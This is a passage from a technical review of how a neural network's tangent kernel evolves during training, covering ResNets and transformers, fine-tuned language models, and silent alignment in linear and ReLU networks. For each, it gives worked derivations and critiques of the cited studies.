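where R is the classification error and the maximum is over α from 0 to 1. If both children misclassify 8% of images and the worst network between them misclassifies 60%, the barrier is 52 percentage points. A barrier near zero means that the children lie in the same basin, a region of weight space in which a straight line of low error connects them.

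Children that separated at the start of training ended up in different basins, but the barrier was close to zero for those that separated after two to three epochs. The parent's kernel velocity fell over the same epochs and levelled off once the barrier had gone. Fort and colleagues found similar results in a 6-layer convolutional network, a wider ResNet, and a ResNet20 without batch normalisation (which rescales activations using the statistics of each minibatch).

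A mathematical argument supports this link. If the Jacobian were constant over a region containing both children, the outputs would be linear in the weights, and the network halfway between the children would output the average of their outputs. With a convex loss, such as the squared loss, the loss of that network would be at most the average of the children's losses, so there would be no barrier. A high barrier therefore suggests that the Jacobian differs considerably between the children, although the argument is only approximate for classification error, which is not convex. A changing kernel does not imply a barrier, because the kernel kept changing after the barrier had vanished. The match in timing is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because many quantities fall steeply in the first epochs of training.

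The later the children separated, the closer their final kernels were to each other. Early minibatch noise therefore affects the final kernel, even when the architecture, data and starting weights are the same. Eigenfunctions from a single run may include patterns that a second run would not reproduce.

### Freezing the kernel partway through

Distances and velocities show that the kernel changes, but not whether the change helps. For that, Fort and colleagues used a linearised restart:

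1. Train the network normally up to epoch t, at a learning rate of 0.1, and call the resulting weights w_t.
2. Replace the network with its linear expansion around those weights, f_lin(x) = f(x; w_t) + J_t(x)(w − w_t), where J_t(x) is the gradient of the output at w_t.
3. Train only this linear model, for 200 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, and record its error at the best stopping point.

The linear model's gradient is always J_t(x), so its kernel stays fixed at K_t. With t = 0, the model uses the initial kernel, as in infinite-width theory. When t was three to four epochs of normal training, the linear model's error was at most a third of its error with the initial kernel. Once t reached a point somewhere between epoch 30 and epoch 90, the linear model essentially matched a network trained normally for all 200 epochs.

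Not all of this improvement is due to the kernel. The linear model starts from the function f(x; w_t), so it already has everything the network has learned by epoch t. Final-kernel regression is a stricter test of the kernel because it doesn't start from that function. Fort and colleagues also chose the stopping point by test error, which makes the linear models look slightly better than they are.

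The wider ResNet's linear models also improved with later restarts, but when Fort and colleagues put the trained weights back into the original network, its accuracy did not improve. Training the linear models had apparently moved the weights outside the region where the expansion describes the network well.

### The low-learning-rate control

A linearised restart freezes the kernel and uses a learning rate a hundred times smaller than normal training. Either difference could explain why early restarts did worse than full training. To separate the two, Fort and colleagues trained copies of the full network from the same epochs at the same low learning rate, 0.001, until they converged, which took about 1,000 epochs.

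For restarts in the first few epochs, the full network reached a lower error than the linear model. A changing kernel is therefore useful early in training even when the steps are small, and the large learning rates used in practice are not the only reason infinite-width theory fails in this phase. The full network's advantage disappeared at about the same time as the error barrier. The full networks trained for longer than the linear models at every restart epoch, so the extra training cannot explain why the advantage disappeared.

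Between the first few epochs and epoch 30 to 90, the linear models did about as well as the full networks at the low learning rate, but neither matched normal training. The further gains from normal training therefore depended on its larger learning rate. The experiment does not show whether the larger rate helped through the kernel's slow drift or in some other way. It does show that the claim that the kernel hardly matters after a few epochs holds only for a network that switches to the low learning rate.

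### A vision transformer over 800 epochs

Fort and colleagues studied only convolutional networks. In *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the kernel of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it from scratch for 800 epochs to reconstruct hidden parts of images, and computed the kernel on ten fixed training points.

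The difference between this kernel and a reference kernel representing the limit of training fell sharply within the first 50 epochs and then stayed near zero. Heat maps of the 10 × 10 matrix showed a clear pattern by epoch 139 and were virtually identical from epoch 219 to epoch 799. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the kernel converges within 50 to 200 epochs, or 6% to 25% of the run.

They did not include a run with a constant learning rate. Their learning rate rose for 40 epochs and then declined along a cosine curve. It was still at about 87% of its peak at epoch 219, so the decline probably does not explain why the kernel had settled by then, though it may well have helped keep the kernel still later in the run.

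The small sample is a more serious limitation. A symmetric 10 × 10 matrix has only 55 distinct entries, and a drift as slow as the one in the ResNets could easily be invisible in a heat map. The result therefore supports a fast early phase in transformers but does not show that the kernel stops changing. Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem that the kernel converges to the reference kernel, but the proof begins by equating the network's evolution with gradient descent under a fixed kernel, which assumes much of the conclusion.

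### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a narrower task. If the fast phase is specific to the start of training from random weights, the kernel should change little during fine-tuning. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) tested this on the kernel of a network's backbone, the part below the output layer. The kernel changed much more slowly when the backbone was pretrained than when it was randomly initialised.

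Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive measurements on large language models, in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*. They compared the kernel before fine-tuning with the kernel after each epoch, using cosine similarity, which is one minus the kernel distance. They tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights and three fine-tuning methods: updating all the weights, LoRA, and IA3. LoRA and IA3 train only a small number of added weights.

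Most similarities were above 0.99. When all the weights were trained, the lowest was about 0.985, for Qwen3-8B. LoRA gave a few lower values. In one run with Llama3-8B-Instruct, for example, the similarity was 0.959 after the first epoch and 0.999 after the second. In longer runs with the same model, it stayed above 0.997 for 50 epochs, except at a very high learning rate that made training diverge.

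Wang and colleagues infer that fine-tuning mainly amplifies feature directions that the model already has. The similarity scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because a single dominant pattern can keep cosine similarity high. Suppose one pattern, in which all outputs rise and fall together, has an eigenvalue of 100, and ten other patterns each have an eigenvalue of 3. If training replaced all ten with entirely new patterns, the similarity would still be 0.991. Yet the ten replaced patterns might be the ones that distinguish the answers in the new task.

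Language models may well have such a dominant pattern. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) measured how similar a model's last-layer features are for different texts. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If 100 texts had feature vectors of equal length and every pair had a similarity of 0.61, the shared pattern would make up about 61% of the trace of the output layer's part of the kernel. CKA removes the shared pattern, so it would be a more demanding test of stability.

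Wang and colleagues also prove that when the similarity is high, training proceeds much as it would with the initial kernel, apart from a change in overall speed. But their bound is loose. At a similarity of 0.99, it allows a discrepancy of up to 14% of the initial kernel's norm times the size of the error signal. This is small compared with the contribution of the fastest patterns, but could exceed the entire contribution of the slow ones.

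Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, prove that the kernel of their transformer model becomes stable during fine-tuning as width grows. It changes by at most an amount of order 1/√d, where d is the width of the layers. The proof relies on the pretrained weights being very close to their random initial values, so in effect it covers fine-tuning after lazy pretraining. It does not explain why the kernel would be stable after rich pretraining, which is the more interesting case for feature learning.

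Sun and Raskutti also tested GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, but they computed its kernel only before fine-tuning. On both the regression and the classification tasks they compared, the model needed fewer examples when the kernel's eigenvalues decayed faster. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in two smaller models, whose accuracy tended to be lower on datasets where the kernel had a higher condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Neither result tests whether the kernel stays constant during fine-tuning, because a kernel can predict which tasks will be easy even if it changes.

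Other work assumes that the kernel is stable. *LARK* (2026), a method for choosing worked solutions from which a language model can learn to reason, lists a stable kernel among its theoretical assumptions. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026), which studies why later fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, makes the weaker assumption that the relative influence of training examples on one another stays roughly the same. Its evidence is a check by Ren and Sutherland (2024) in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites the same check, so it is not independent evidence. Huang and colleagues note that the check covered fine-tuning of all the weights over a limited period, which matches their own experiments. The result may not hold for longer training.

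It is not yet known whether the kernel also changes quickly at first and slowly afterwards in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on rewards for its own outputs. Tomihari uses the kernel to analyse one update at a time, so the analysis does not need to assume that the kernel is stable. Tomihari also tracked how the weights moved and found that the output layer approached its final values sooner than the other layers, but this does not show how far the kernel moved.

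### Language-model pretraining

No published study appears to have tracked the tangent kernel through language model pretraining, where a fast early phase would be most likely. The closest study is *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), which follows the spectrum of language models' internal activations across saved checkpoints. Its pretraining checkpoints come from two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, and the OLMo-2 runs cover about 4 trillion tokens.

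These spectra give a partial view of the tangent kernel, because the inner products of the last layer's activations form the output layer's contribution to it. The study found three phases during pretraining, in the intermediate layers as well as the last. Language models may therefore not follow the ResNets' pattern of fast change for a few epochs and then steady drift. However, the spectra contain only eigenvalues, so they cannot show whether or when the eigenvectors settle.

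## Alignment before the loss falls in networks with small initial weights

Fort and colleagues found that a ResNet's kernel changes fastest in the first epochs of training, but their measurements do not show how much of that change happens before the network starts to fit its targets. If the kernel's shape settles before the fitting starts, the trained network is an ordinary kernel machine with a kernel that training has adapted to the data.

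Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, showed that the kernel can align with the target while the loss curve is still flat in networks that start from small weights and train on whitened data, meaning inputs transformed so that they vary equally in every direction. They named this effect silent alignment. Their clearest case is a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

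### The kernel turns towards the target

A linear network has no activation functions, so it can compute only linear functions of its input. Its layers still multiply one another, which makes the output a nonlinear function of the weights, and so the tangent kernel changes during training. With D inputs and N hidden units, the network is

f(x) = a′Wx

where W is the N × D matrix of first-layer weights and a is the vector of N output weights. The target is sβ·x. The unit vector β is the target's direction in input space, and s is its strength. The starting weights are random, with variance σ²/D in W and σ²/N in a, and σ is small.

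The gradient of f(x) with respect to a is Wx, and the gradient with respect to W is the matrix ax′. The inner products for two inputs x and x̃ add up to

K(x, x̃) = x′W′Wx̃ + |a|² x′x̃.

The term |a|² x′x̃ treats every input direction alike whatever the weights are, so any trace of the task has to come from W′W.

If the loss is half the squared error averaged over the data, gradient flow on whitened inputs gives

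da/dt = We and dW/dt = ae′, with e = sβ − W′a.

Here W′a holds the coefficients of the linear function that the network currently computes, and e is the remaining error in those coefficients. At the start, W′a is of order σ², so e is almost exactly sβ. Writing p for Wβ, the equations become

da/dt = sp and dp/dt = sa.

The sum a + p therefore grows as exp(st), while the difference a − p shrinks as exp(−st). Before long a and p are nearly equal and growing together. In any direction v perpendicular to β, Wv does not change at all. As a result, W′W gains a growing part |p|²ββ′, |a|² grows at the same rate, and the kernel approaches

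K(x, x̃) ≈ |a|² x′(ββ′ + I)x̃.

The network now learns the target direction twice as fast as any other. If N equals D and the starting weights have their average sizes, the ratio of the two speeds at time t is 1 + tanh²(st), which does not depend on the initial scale σ. The ratio starts at 1, reaches 1.58 at time 1/s and 1.93 at time 2/s, and never exceeds 2.

For s = 1 and σ = 0.01, more than half of the kernel's change in direction has occurred by time 1. At that point, the network's coefficient along β is about 0.0004, compared with a target of 1, and the loss has fallen by less than 0.1%.

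The disk and portrait experiments did not show whether a pattern could appear in the kernel before it appeared in the outputs. In this network, the kernel's top eigenfunction becomes the target, β·x, while the loss is still flat. The coefficients W′a turn towards β over the same period but are too small to affect the loss, so a magnified plot of the outputs would show the same pattern as the top eigenfunction. The kernel takes its final shape well before the outputs reach their final size, but not well before the outputs take their final shape.

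An aligned kernel could help a network learn related tasks even before the loss on its original task falls. Atanasov and colleagues calculated how well regression with a kernel of the form x′(Aββ′ + I)x̃ learns a new linear task from a few examples. For tasks similar to the original one, the error was lower when A was larger.

### Afterwards only the scale changes

To follow the kernel once the outputs are no longer small, Atanasov and colleagues use the difference aa′ − WW′, which is constant during training. By the equations above, aa′ and WW′ have the same time derivative, Wea′ + ae′W′, so the difference keeps its initial value, which is of order σ².

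Once |a|² is much larger than σ², this makes WW′ almost equal to aa′. W is then approximately rank one, with W ≈ ar′ for some unit vector r, and r already points along β after the alignment phase. It stays there because the error e also points along β when W = aβ′, so training only rescales a and W. The kernel remains |a|² x′(ββ′ + I)x̃, and only the factor |a|² changes.

That factor is also the network's coefficient along β. Calling it c, the equations reduce to dc/dt = 2c(s − c), with the solution

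c(t) = s / (1 + (s/c₀ − 1) exp(−2st))

where c₀ is a starting value of order σ². This is an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for a long time, rises steeply and levels off at s.

Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the rise occurs at about (1/s) log(s/σ²), which is 9.2 for s = 1 and σ = 0.01, while the alignment time is about 1. Their estimate gives only the order of magnitude. With c₀ = σ², the curve reaches its midpoint at half the estimated time, about 4.6, and the fit is practically complete by 9.2. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, prove a formula with the same factor of one half for a closely related network.

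Shrinking σ can make the gap between the two times arbitrarily large, because it lengthens the fitting time without changing the alignment time. The gap grows slowly, though, since making the initial weights a hundred times smaller only doubles the fitting time, from 4.6 to 9.2.

### Why the result is final-kernel regression

Suppose that the kernel has a small size ε until time τ, while its shape is changing, and that afterwards it equals g(t)K_∞, where K_∞ is the final kernel and g(t) is a growing number. Up to time τ, the outputs can change by at most an amount of order ετ. After that they obey

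df/dt = −g(t) K_∞ (f − y).

If we measure time on a clock that runs at speed g(t), the factor g(t) disappears and the equation describes training with the fixed kernel K_∞. Training with a fixed kernel from outputs near zero ends at kernel regression, so the final function is

f(x) = k_∞(x)′ K_∞⁻¹ y

plus an error of order ετ, where k_∞(x) lists the final kernel's entries between x and the training points. In a linear network with L layers, ε is of order σ^(2L−2) and τ of order σ^(2−L), so the error is of order σ^L and vanishes for small starting weights.

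In the earlier example with one training point, final-kernel regression predicted 1, but the output ended at 0.5 because the kernel changed halfway through the fit. If the kernel had changed when only 0.1% of the error was gone, the output would have ended at 0.999.

However, showing that the learned kernel matters requires a nonlinear network, because in a linear network the initial kernel leads to the same final function. With fewer data points than input dimensions, many linear functions fit the data exactly. Their coefficients have the form sβ + b, where β lies in the span of the training inputs and b is perpendicular to all of them. Regression with the kernel x′(Aββ′ + I)x̃ picks the function that minimises s²/(1 + A) + |b|². The minimum is at b = 0 for every A, so the initial isotropic kernel (A = 0) and the aligned kernel give the same function.

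### Deeper networks

With L layers, the same kind of conservation law links each pair of neighbouring layers. Small starting weights then force every layer to have rank one and the same size u. The gradient for the first layer contributes u^(2L−2) x′x̃ to the kernel, and each of the other L − 1 layers contributes u^(2L−2)(β·x)(β·x̃) once the network has aligned. The total is

K(x, x̃) = u^(2L−2) x′((L − 1)ββ′ + I)x̃.

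A network with L layers thus learns the target direction L times as fast as any other. On whitened data with D input dimensions, the kernel has one eigenvalue proportional to L and D − 1 eigenvalues proportional to 1, so the kernel-target alignment is L/√(L² + D − 1). For D = 30, this gives:

| Kernel | Speed of the target direction relative to others | Kernel-target alignment | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
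| Isotropic | 1 | 0.18 | 30.0 |
| Aligned, L = 2 | 2 | 0.35 | 29.6 |
| Aligned, L = 3 | 3 | 0.49 | 28.9 |
| Aligned, L = 10 | 10 | 0.88 | 21.6 |

These are the values after alignment is complete, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the kernel is still changing direction. With 784 equally varying inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, a fully aligned two-layer network scores only 0.07. Silent alignment depends on whether the score has stopped changing by the time the loss falls.

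The effective rank barely changes in the shallow networks. Baratin and colleagues saw it fall to less than 10% of its initial value in VGG19, so that fall must have causes that this model leaves out, such as the structure of real images.

Deeper networks end up more strongly aligned, but their alignment is less clearly separated in time from the fall in the loss. In a two-layer network, each layer's gradient is proportional to the size of the other layer, so both layers grow at the relative rate s however small they are. In a three-layer network, each layer's gradient is proportional to the product of the other two layers, which are both small, so the relative rate starts at only about sσ. With L ≥ 3 layers, the weights change direction and grow slowly until they are larger, so alignment and fitting both take a time of order σ^(2−L)/s. If u starts at 0.01 and s = 1, an aligned network needs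 a time of about 100 to fit its target at L = 3, and about 5,000 at L = 4. Smaller starting weights lengthen the alignment time and the fitting time by the same factor, so they no longer make alignment earlier relative to fitting.

In simulations, Atanasov and colleagues trained three-layer linear networks with 30 inputs and 50 hidden units from several initial weight scales σ. They recorded when the cosine similarity between the first layer's W′W and ββ′ reached one half, and when the loss had halved. Both times grew in proportion to 1/σ, and the first layer still aligned before the loss halved. According to Martin and colleagues, a rigorous account of this order in deeper networks is an open problem.

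### Several outputs

With several outputs, the target is a matrix, which one can split into modes. Each mode pairs an input direction with an output direction and has its own strength. A mode of strength sᵢ aligns in a time of about 1/sᵢ and enters the outputs at a time of order (1/sᵢ) log(sᵢ/σ²). For the whole kernel to align before any of the loss falls, the weakest mode has to align before the network fits the strongest:

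1/s_min ≪ (1/s_max) log(s_max/σ²).

This condition is hard to meet. If the strengths range from 0.1 to 1 and σ = 0.01, the weakest mode takes about 10 units of time to align, and by then the network has fitted the strongest mode.

Martin and colleagues analyse a two-layer network on whitened data in which the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow together, giving very many modes. The output weights start at zero, and a small number ρ sets the squared size of the first layer at the start. As ρ goes to zero, the directions align at times that do not depend on ρ, but a mode of strength sᵢ enters the outputs only at time log(1/ρ)/(2sᵢ). The loss falls in one step per mode when there are few modes, but the steps merge into a smooth decline when there are very many.

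The top k directions also separate from the rest at a guaranteed rate. Their misalignment falls at least as fast as exp(−2(s_k − s_{k+1})t), so the guarantee is weak when the neighbouring strengths s_k and s_{k+1} are close. When the strengths form a continuous range, the guaranteed rate drops to 1/t. The top eigenspace could therefore settle late if its boundary falls between two modes of similar strength.

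After all the directions have settled, the kernel still changes in more than scale. In a two-layer network, each kernel eigenvector pairs the output direction of one mode with the input direction of the same or another mode. Its eigenvalue is, up to a small constant, the sum of the sizes those two modes have reached. Since the modes grow one after another, the ratios between the eigenvalues keep changing while the loss falls. The eigenfunctions would then show early which patterns the network will learn, but their eigenvalues at that point would be a poor guide to the final kernel.

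Atanasov and colleagues trained networks on all ten classes of whitened MNIST. Two-layer linear networks behaved much as they had with one output. Deeper linear networks learned the modes at widely separated times, and alignment no longer clearly preceded the fall in the loss.

### Tests on nonlinear networks

A scaling argument suggests that nonlinear networks also change their kernels early. In some networks, such as a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by the Lth power of that factor. With weights of size σ, the ratio that Chizat and colleagues use to detect lazy training is of order σ^(−L) in these networks. For two layers and σ = 0.01, the ratio is about 10,000, so the kernel changes far faster than the loss. This does not guarantee that the kernel finishes changing before the loss falls, so Atanasov and colleagues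 had to test that by experiment.

A two-layer ReLU network was trained to tell zeros from ones using 1,000 whitened MNIST images. The alignment score had levelled off by about t = 50, but the kernel's size and the loss began to change only at about t = 300. On test images, regression with the final kernel closely matched the trained network's outputs, while regression with the initial kernel did not, so the change in the kernel had affected what the network learned. The same experiment on 1,000 whitened CIFAR-10 images from two classes gave a similar result.

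Their most realistic test used a Wide-ResNet (a convolutional network with more channels per layer than an ordinary ResNet) trained on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Alignment had finished by the time the kernel started to grow substantially, and the network's outputs correlated strongly with the predictions of kernel regression using the final kernel. In versions with more layers or channels, the alignment score was already close to its final value when the kernel had reached 10% of its final size.

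This test departs from the theory in two ways. The first layer started with large weights (σ = 6, compared with 0.3 in the intermediate blocks) because small ones made learning less stable and alignment worse. Atanasov and colleagues also trained the network with Adam but computed the plain kernel, because their software did not support the kernel weighted by Adam's step sizes. The agreement is encouraging, but the theory does not predict it for Adam.

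### Unwhitened data turn the kernel the wrong way

The derivation requires whitened inputs, whose covariance matrix Σ is the identity. In general, the first layer obeys dW/dt = ae′Σ, so from a small start W grows along Σβ instead of β, which gives extra weight to directions in which the inputs vary a lot. But a linear network that has fitted its target computes sβ·x, which requires W = aβ′. The weights therefore have to turn from Σβ to β. They turn appreciably only once the outputs are no longer small, so this happens while the loss is falling.

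For example, if two inputs have variances 9 and 1 and the target direction is β = (0.6, 0.8), then Σβ = (5.4, 0.8), which is about 45 degrees away from β. The network could remove at most 87% of the loss by fitting along Σβ alone, and it has to turn toward β to remove the remaining 13%.

The difference is much harder to see over the data, where the patterns (Σβ)·x and β·x have a correlation of 0.93. The correlation is high because the input on which they agree best also varies most. Someone looking at the early kernel could easily mistake its new rank-one pattern for the target and miss how little weight it gives to the second input.

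*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) works out the whole training path for inputs whose variance is large in one direction and equal across all others. It reduces the two-layer linear network to two variables, the network's weight along Σβ and its weight along the perpendicular direction needed to reach β. The weight along Σβ grows first, on the same S-shaped curve as with whitened data, and causes a sharp drop in the loss. The other weight then grows while the loss declines more smoothly, at a speed set by the input variance in that direction.

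In their main simulation, with 30 inputs, the dominant direction has 21 times the variance of the others and a cosine of 0.3 with the target. Σβ is therefore about 64 degrees from β. A fit along Σβ alone would leave about 29% of the loss, so the realignment is a substantial part of training. The realignment disappears only if the dominant direction is exactly parallel or perpendicular to the target. Watanabe and colleagues also give an upper bound on how long it takes, but the bound assumes that the weight along Σβ does not drop below its final value during that time.

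Martin and colleagues suggest that early alignment should survive without whitening, because the terms involving Σ in their equations are negligible at the start. This is compatible with the failure on unwhitened data. The early directions in their network align with the correlations between inputs and targets, which for a single output form the vector sΣβ. The kernel therefore still aligns before the loss falls, but with a direction that has to change later in training.

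In a linear network, the detour does not affect the final function, which still has the smallest coefficients that fit the data. Regression with the final kernel gives the same function, but not because of silent alignment. In a nonlinear network, the detour can change the final function. Atanasov and colleagues tested this with a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. They whitened the images to varying degrees by raising the singular values of the data matrix to a power between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the images unchanged and 0 whitens them fully.

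The closer the images were to fully whitened, the sooner the alignment score settled and the better final-kernel regression matched the network. With less whitening, the loss fell on several timescales at once, and the alignment score kept changing while the loss fell. Even on the least whitened images, final-kernel regression did much better than initial-kernel regression. When the Wide-ResNet was trained on 100 unwhitened images, its loss also fell considerably before the alignment score reached its final value.

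Ordinary images are far from whitened, since a few smooth patterns of light and dark account for most of their variation. Fully whitening 1,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each makes every pair practically orthogonal, so no two resemble each other before training. For ordinary data, then, we should expect the kernel to change direction partly before the loss falls and partly during the fall, and it is uncertain how well regression with the final kernel approximates the trained network.

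### Later tests on ordinary images

In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) later found signs of silent alignment without any whitening. They divided each network's output by a constant γ, with larger values giving stronger feature learning, and trained by stochastic gradient descent on a fresh batch of images at each step. At large γ, the loss stayed on a long plateau and then dropped, sometimes in several stages. Alignment with the labels rose during the plateau in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers.

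These results give only limited support to final-kernel regression. The main example uses only the output layer's contribution to the tangent kernel. In the convolutional network, the alignment score rose only slightly before the loss dropped, then decreased as smaller eigenvalues grew. The kernel's shape was therefore still changing while the network fitted its targets.

The result also depends on how one measures the kernel's size. The 2024 study divided by the sum of the eigenvalues, because the usual Frobenius norm sometimes produced a dip in alignment before the loss fell. The two versions can move in opposite directions for the same kernel. Suppose that 100 eigenvalues all start at 1, and that training raises the target's eigenvalue to 9 and that of an unrelated pattern to 100. The Frobenius version falls from 0.10 to 0.09, while the version that divides by the sum rises from 0.01 to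 0.04. The 2024 score can therefore rise when the target gains on most of the other patterns, even if the kernel grows mainly along an unrelated one.

Silent alignment may also depend on the optimiser. The 2024 study argues that it does not occur with Adam or with SignSGD, a simpler method that moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient. These methods leave the flat region around zero at once because tiny gradients do not slow them down. However, the argument rests on a model with a single repeated weight, which has no directions to align, so it concerns how long the plateau lasts more than whether alignment comes before the loss falls.

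In the two-layer linear network, a sign-based method would also make W grow first along the signs of β's entries rather than along β itself. If those entries are random Gaussian numbers, the sign vector has a cosine of only about 0.80 with β, so the kernel would have to turn later even on whitened data. Yet the 2021 Wide-ResNet was trained with Adam, and its alignment score settled before its kernel grew. Neither study explains this discrepancy, which matters for language models because they are usually trained with Adam or a variant of it on unwhitened data.

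## Why alignment speeds training and grows with the learning rate

An aligned kernel speeds up training because the target lies mostly along the eigenvectors that the network learns fastest. Shan and Bordelon calculated that a kernel whose features changed only to speed up learning would end as the initial kernel plus a multiple of yy′. Later studies derived nearly the same formula in other ways, and one of them explains why larger learning rates produce more strongly aligned kernels.

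### Features that move to speed up learning

In the toy model, a matrix Ψ holds one column of features per training point, and the kernel is K = Ψ′Ψ. The error is Δ = f − y. At each step, the outputs follow ordinary kernel gradient descent. At the same time, the features move in the direction that most reduces the error left after that step, at a relative rate γ. In the limit of small steps, and with time measured in units that absorb the learning rate, this gives

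dΔ/dt = −KΔ and dΨ/dt = γΨΔΔ′.

The second equation makes K grow at the rate γ(KΔΔ′ + ΔΔ′K). The first makes γΔΔ′ shrink at exactly the same rate, so the sum K + γΔΔ′ never changes. If the outputs start at zero, Δ goes from −y to 0, and the final kernel is

K_∞ = K₀ + γyy′.

With γ = 0 the kernel stays fixed, and larger values give stronger alignment. In the earlier four-point example, where K₀ is the identity, γ = 0.1 raises the alignment from 0.50 to 0.63, and γ = 1 raises it to 0.94.

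The conserved sum also determines when the kernel aligns. At any moment K = K₀ + γ(yy′ − ΔΔ′), so the kernel changes only as the error falls. Silent alignment is still possible if the initial kernel is small, because a slight fall in error then changes the kernel by a large factor. If K₀ is 0.01 times the identity and γ = 1, learning along the target direction is already five times as fast as along the others when the squared error has fallen by 1%. If K₀ is the identity, it reaches that ratio only at the end of training.

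Shan and Bordelon conclude that a positive γ always makes the loss fall faster. Their inequality requires (y·Δ)² ≥ |Δ|⁴, which can fail when the initial eigenvalues are very unequal. One example has two points with targets 1 and 0.5, a diagonal initial kernel K₀ with entries 1 and 0.001, and γ = 1. By time 3 the squared error has fallen from 1.25 to 0.12, compared with 0.25 for a frozen kernel. For a while after that, however, the adapted kernel reduces the remaining error more slowly than K₀ would.

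Shan and Bordelon varied the speed of feature learning in a Wide-ResNet by dividing its output by a number, also written γ, and multiplying its learning rate by γ². The loss initially falls at the same speed, but the tangent features change γ times as fast. This is the reverse of the scaling that Chizat and colleagues used to produce lazy training. On 100 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, the kernel hardly changed at γ = 1. At larger values it aligned sooner and more strongly, and the loss fell faster once alignment had begun. A toy model gave similar curves when its rate was fitted to the alignment at the start and end of one run. Because the fit guarantees agreement at those two points, only the shape of the curves between them tests the model.

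### How a ReLU network aligns

The toy model shows that alignment would help, but it doesn't explain why networks align. Its features follow the gradient of the next step's loss by assumption, whereas a network's weights follow the gradient of the current loss and its tangent features change as a by-product. Shan and Bordelon therefore derived alignment separately for deep linear networks, using the small-weight argument from the previous section, and for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

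In the ReLU network, a training step changes a hidden unit's activation on each point where the unit is active, in proportion to the unit's output weight times that point's remaining error, y − f. Early in training y − f is almost y, so each unit's activations gain a multiple of the targets at the points where it is active. The output layer's part of the kernel consists of inner products of these activations, and it grows along y about P/2 times as fast as along an average direction, where P is the number of training points. The hidden layer's part grows at the same rate in all directions, which limits how strongly the whole kernel aligns.

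The derivation assumes that the inputs are orthogonal, that no unit switches on or off for any point, and that the outputs always correlate positively with the labels. In a test with 100 points and 2,000 hidden units, the two parts of the kernel grew as predicted. The labels in this test were random, so the kernel can align with the training labels even when there is no rule that could carry over to new data.

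### A separate kernel for each output

A classifier with ten outputs has ten per-class kernels, and their average can align with all ten targets in two ways. Each kernel might align with every target, or each might align mainly with its own class's target. Shan and Bordelon call the second case kernel specialisation. To detect it, they divided the alignment between output c's kernel and class d's target by the average alignment of all ten kernels with that target. This ratio was highest when c and d were the same class, both in a fully connected network trained on MNIST digits and in a convolutional network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes.

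Specialisation comes from the hidden layer's part of the kernel, because the output layer's part is the same for every class. As output c learns its target, its weights grow on the units that are active for class c. If the classes point in perpendicular directions, only about half of those units are also active for any other given class. The hidden layer's part of output c's kernel should therefore grow about twice as fast along class c's target as along any other. A network trained on ten well-separated Gaussian clusters showed this ratio.

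A linear network has no units that switch on and off, so its per-class kernels remain the same as long as the targets are similar enough in size and structure. A four-layer linear network with ten outputs showed no specialisation. In nonlinear classifiers, then, the eigenfunctions of one output's kernel are more informative about that output's class than those of the averaged kernel.

### Alignment that leaves the predictions unchanged

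*An Adaptive Tangent Feature Perspective of Neural Networks* (LeJeune and Alemohammad, 2023) replaces the network with a linear model whose features can adapt. The model multiplies the initial tangent features by a matrix M, which starts as the identity. Of all the solutions that fit the data, the model uses the one that changes the weights and M the least, where a penalty measures M's distance from the identity.

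If the penalty treats all directions alike, the best M stretches a single direction by a factor s ≥ 1. The kernel becomes

K(x, x̃) = K₀(x, x̃) + κ g(x)g(x̃)

where g(x) is the total change in the output at x and κ is a number that is zero when s = 1. On the training points g equals y if the outputs start at zero, so this is Shan and Bordelon's final kernel again. The factor s increases with the distance the weights would have to move if the features were fixed, so a target that suits the initial features poorly produces more alignment.

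However, the predictions are exactly the same as those of regression with the initial kernel, because g already solves that regression and adding any positive multiple of g(x)g(x̃) to the kernel doesn't change the solution. A kernel can therefore align strongly with its target and speed up training without changing the predictions on new inputs.

The predictions change only if the model has more structure. When each weight matrix has its own row and column transformations, the model favours large low-rank changes, which concentrate on a few directions, but still allows small changes in many others to absorb noise.

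LeJeune and Alemohammad tested the link between difficulty and alignment on 500 MNIST images of twos and threes. The easy targets were a linear fit to the class labels from the last-layer features of another untrained network, and the hard targets were the signs of those values. The hard targets gave a higher alignment. The kernel was also especially large for digits near the boundary between the signs, where the linear fit left the largest errors. This kernel was built from tangent features averaged along the straight line from the initial to the final weights. They report that in limited unpublished observations the final kernel looked much like a rescaled version of the averaged one.

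*Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective* (Takakura and Suzuki, 2024) derives alignment from the training objective. The network averages over its hidden units, so the units keep moving even at infinite width, and its output layer adjusts instantly to the hidden layer. Training the hidden layer then amounts to choosing a kernel. For squared loss without label noise, the fitting part of the objective is proportional to y′(K + cI)⁻¹y, where K comes from the hidden features and c from the regularisation. Lowering this quantity raises a lower bound on the alignment, so minimising the ordinary loss encourages alignment.

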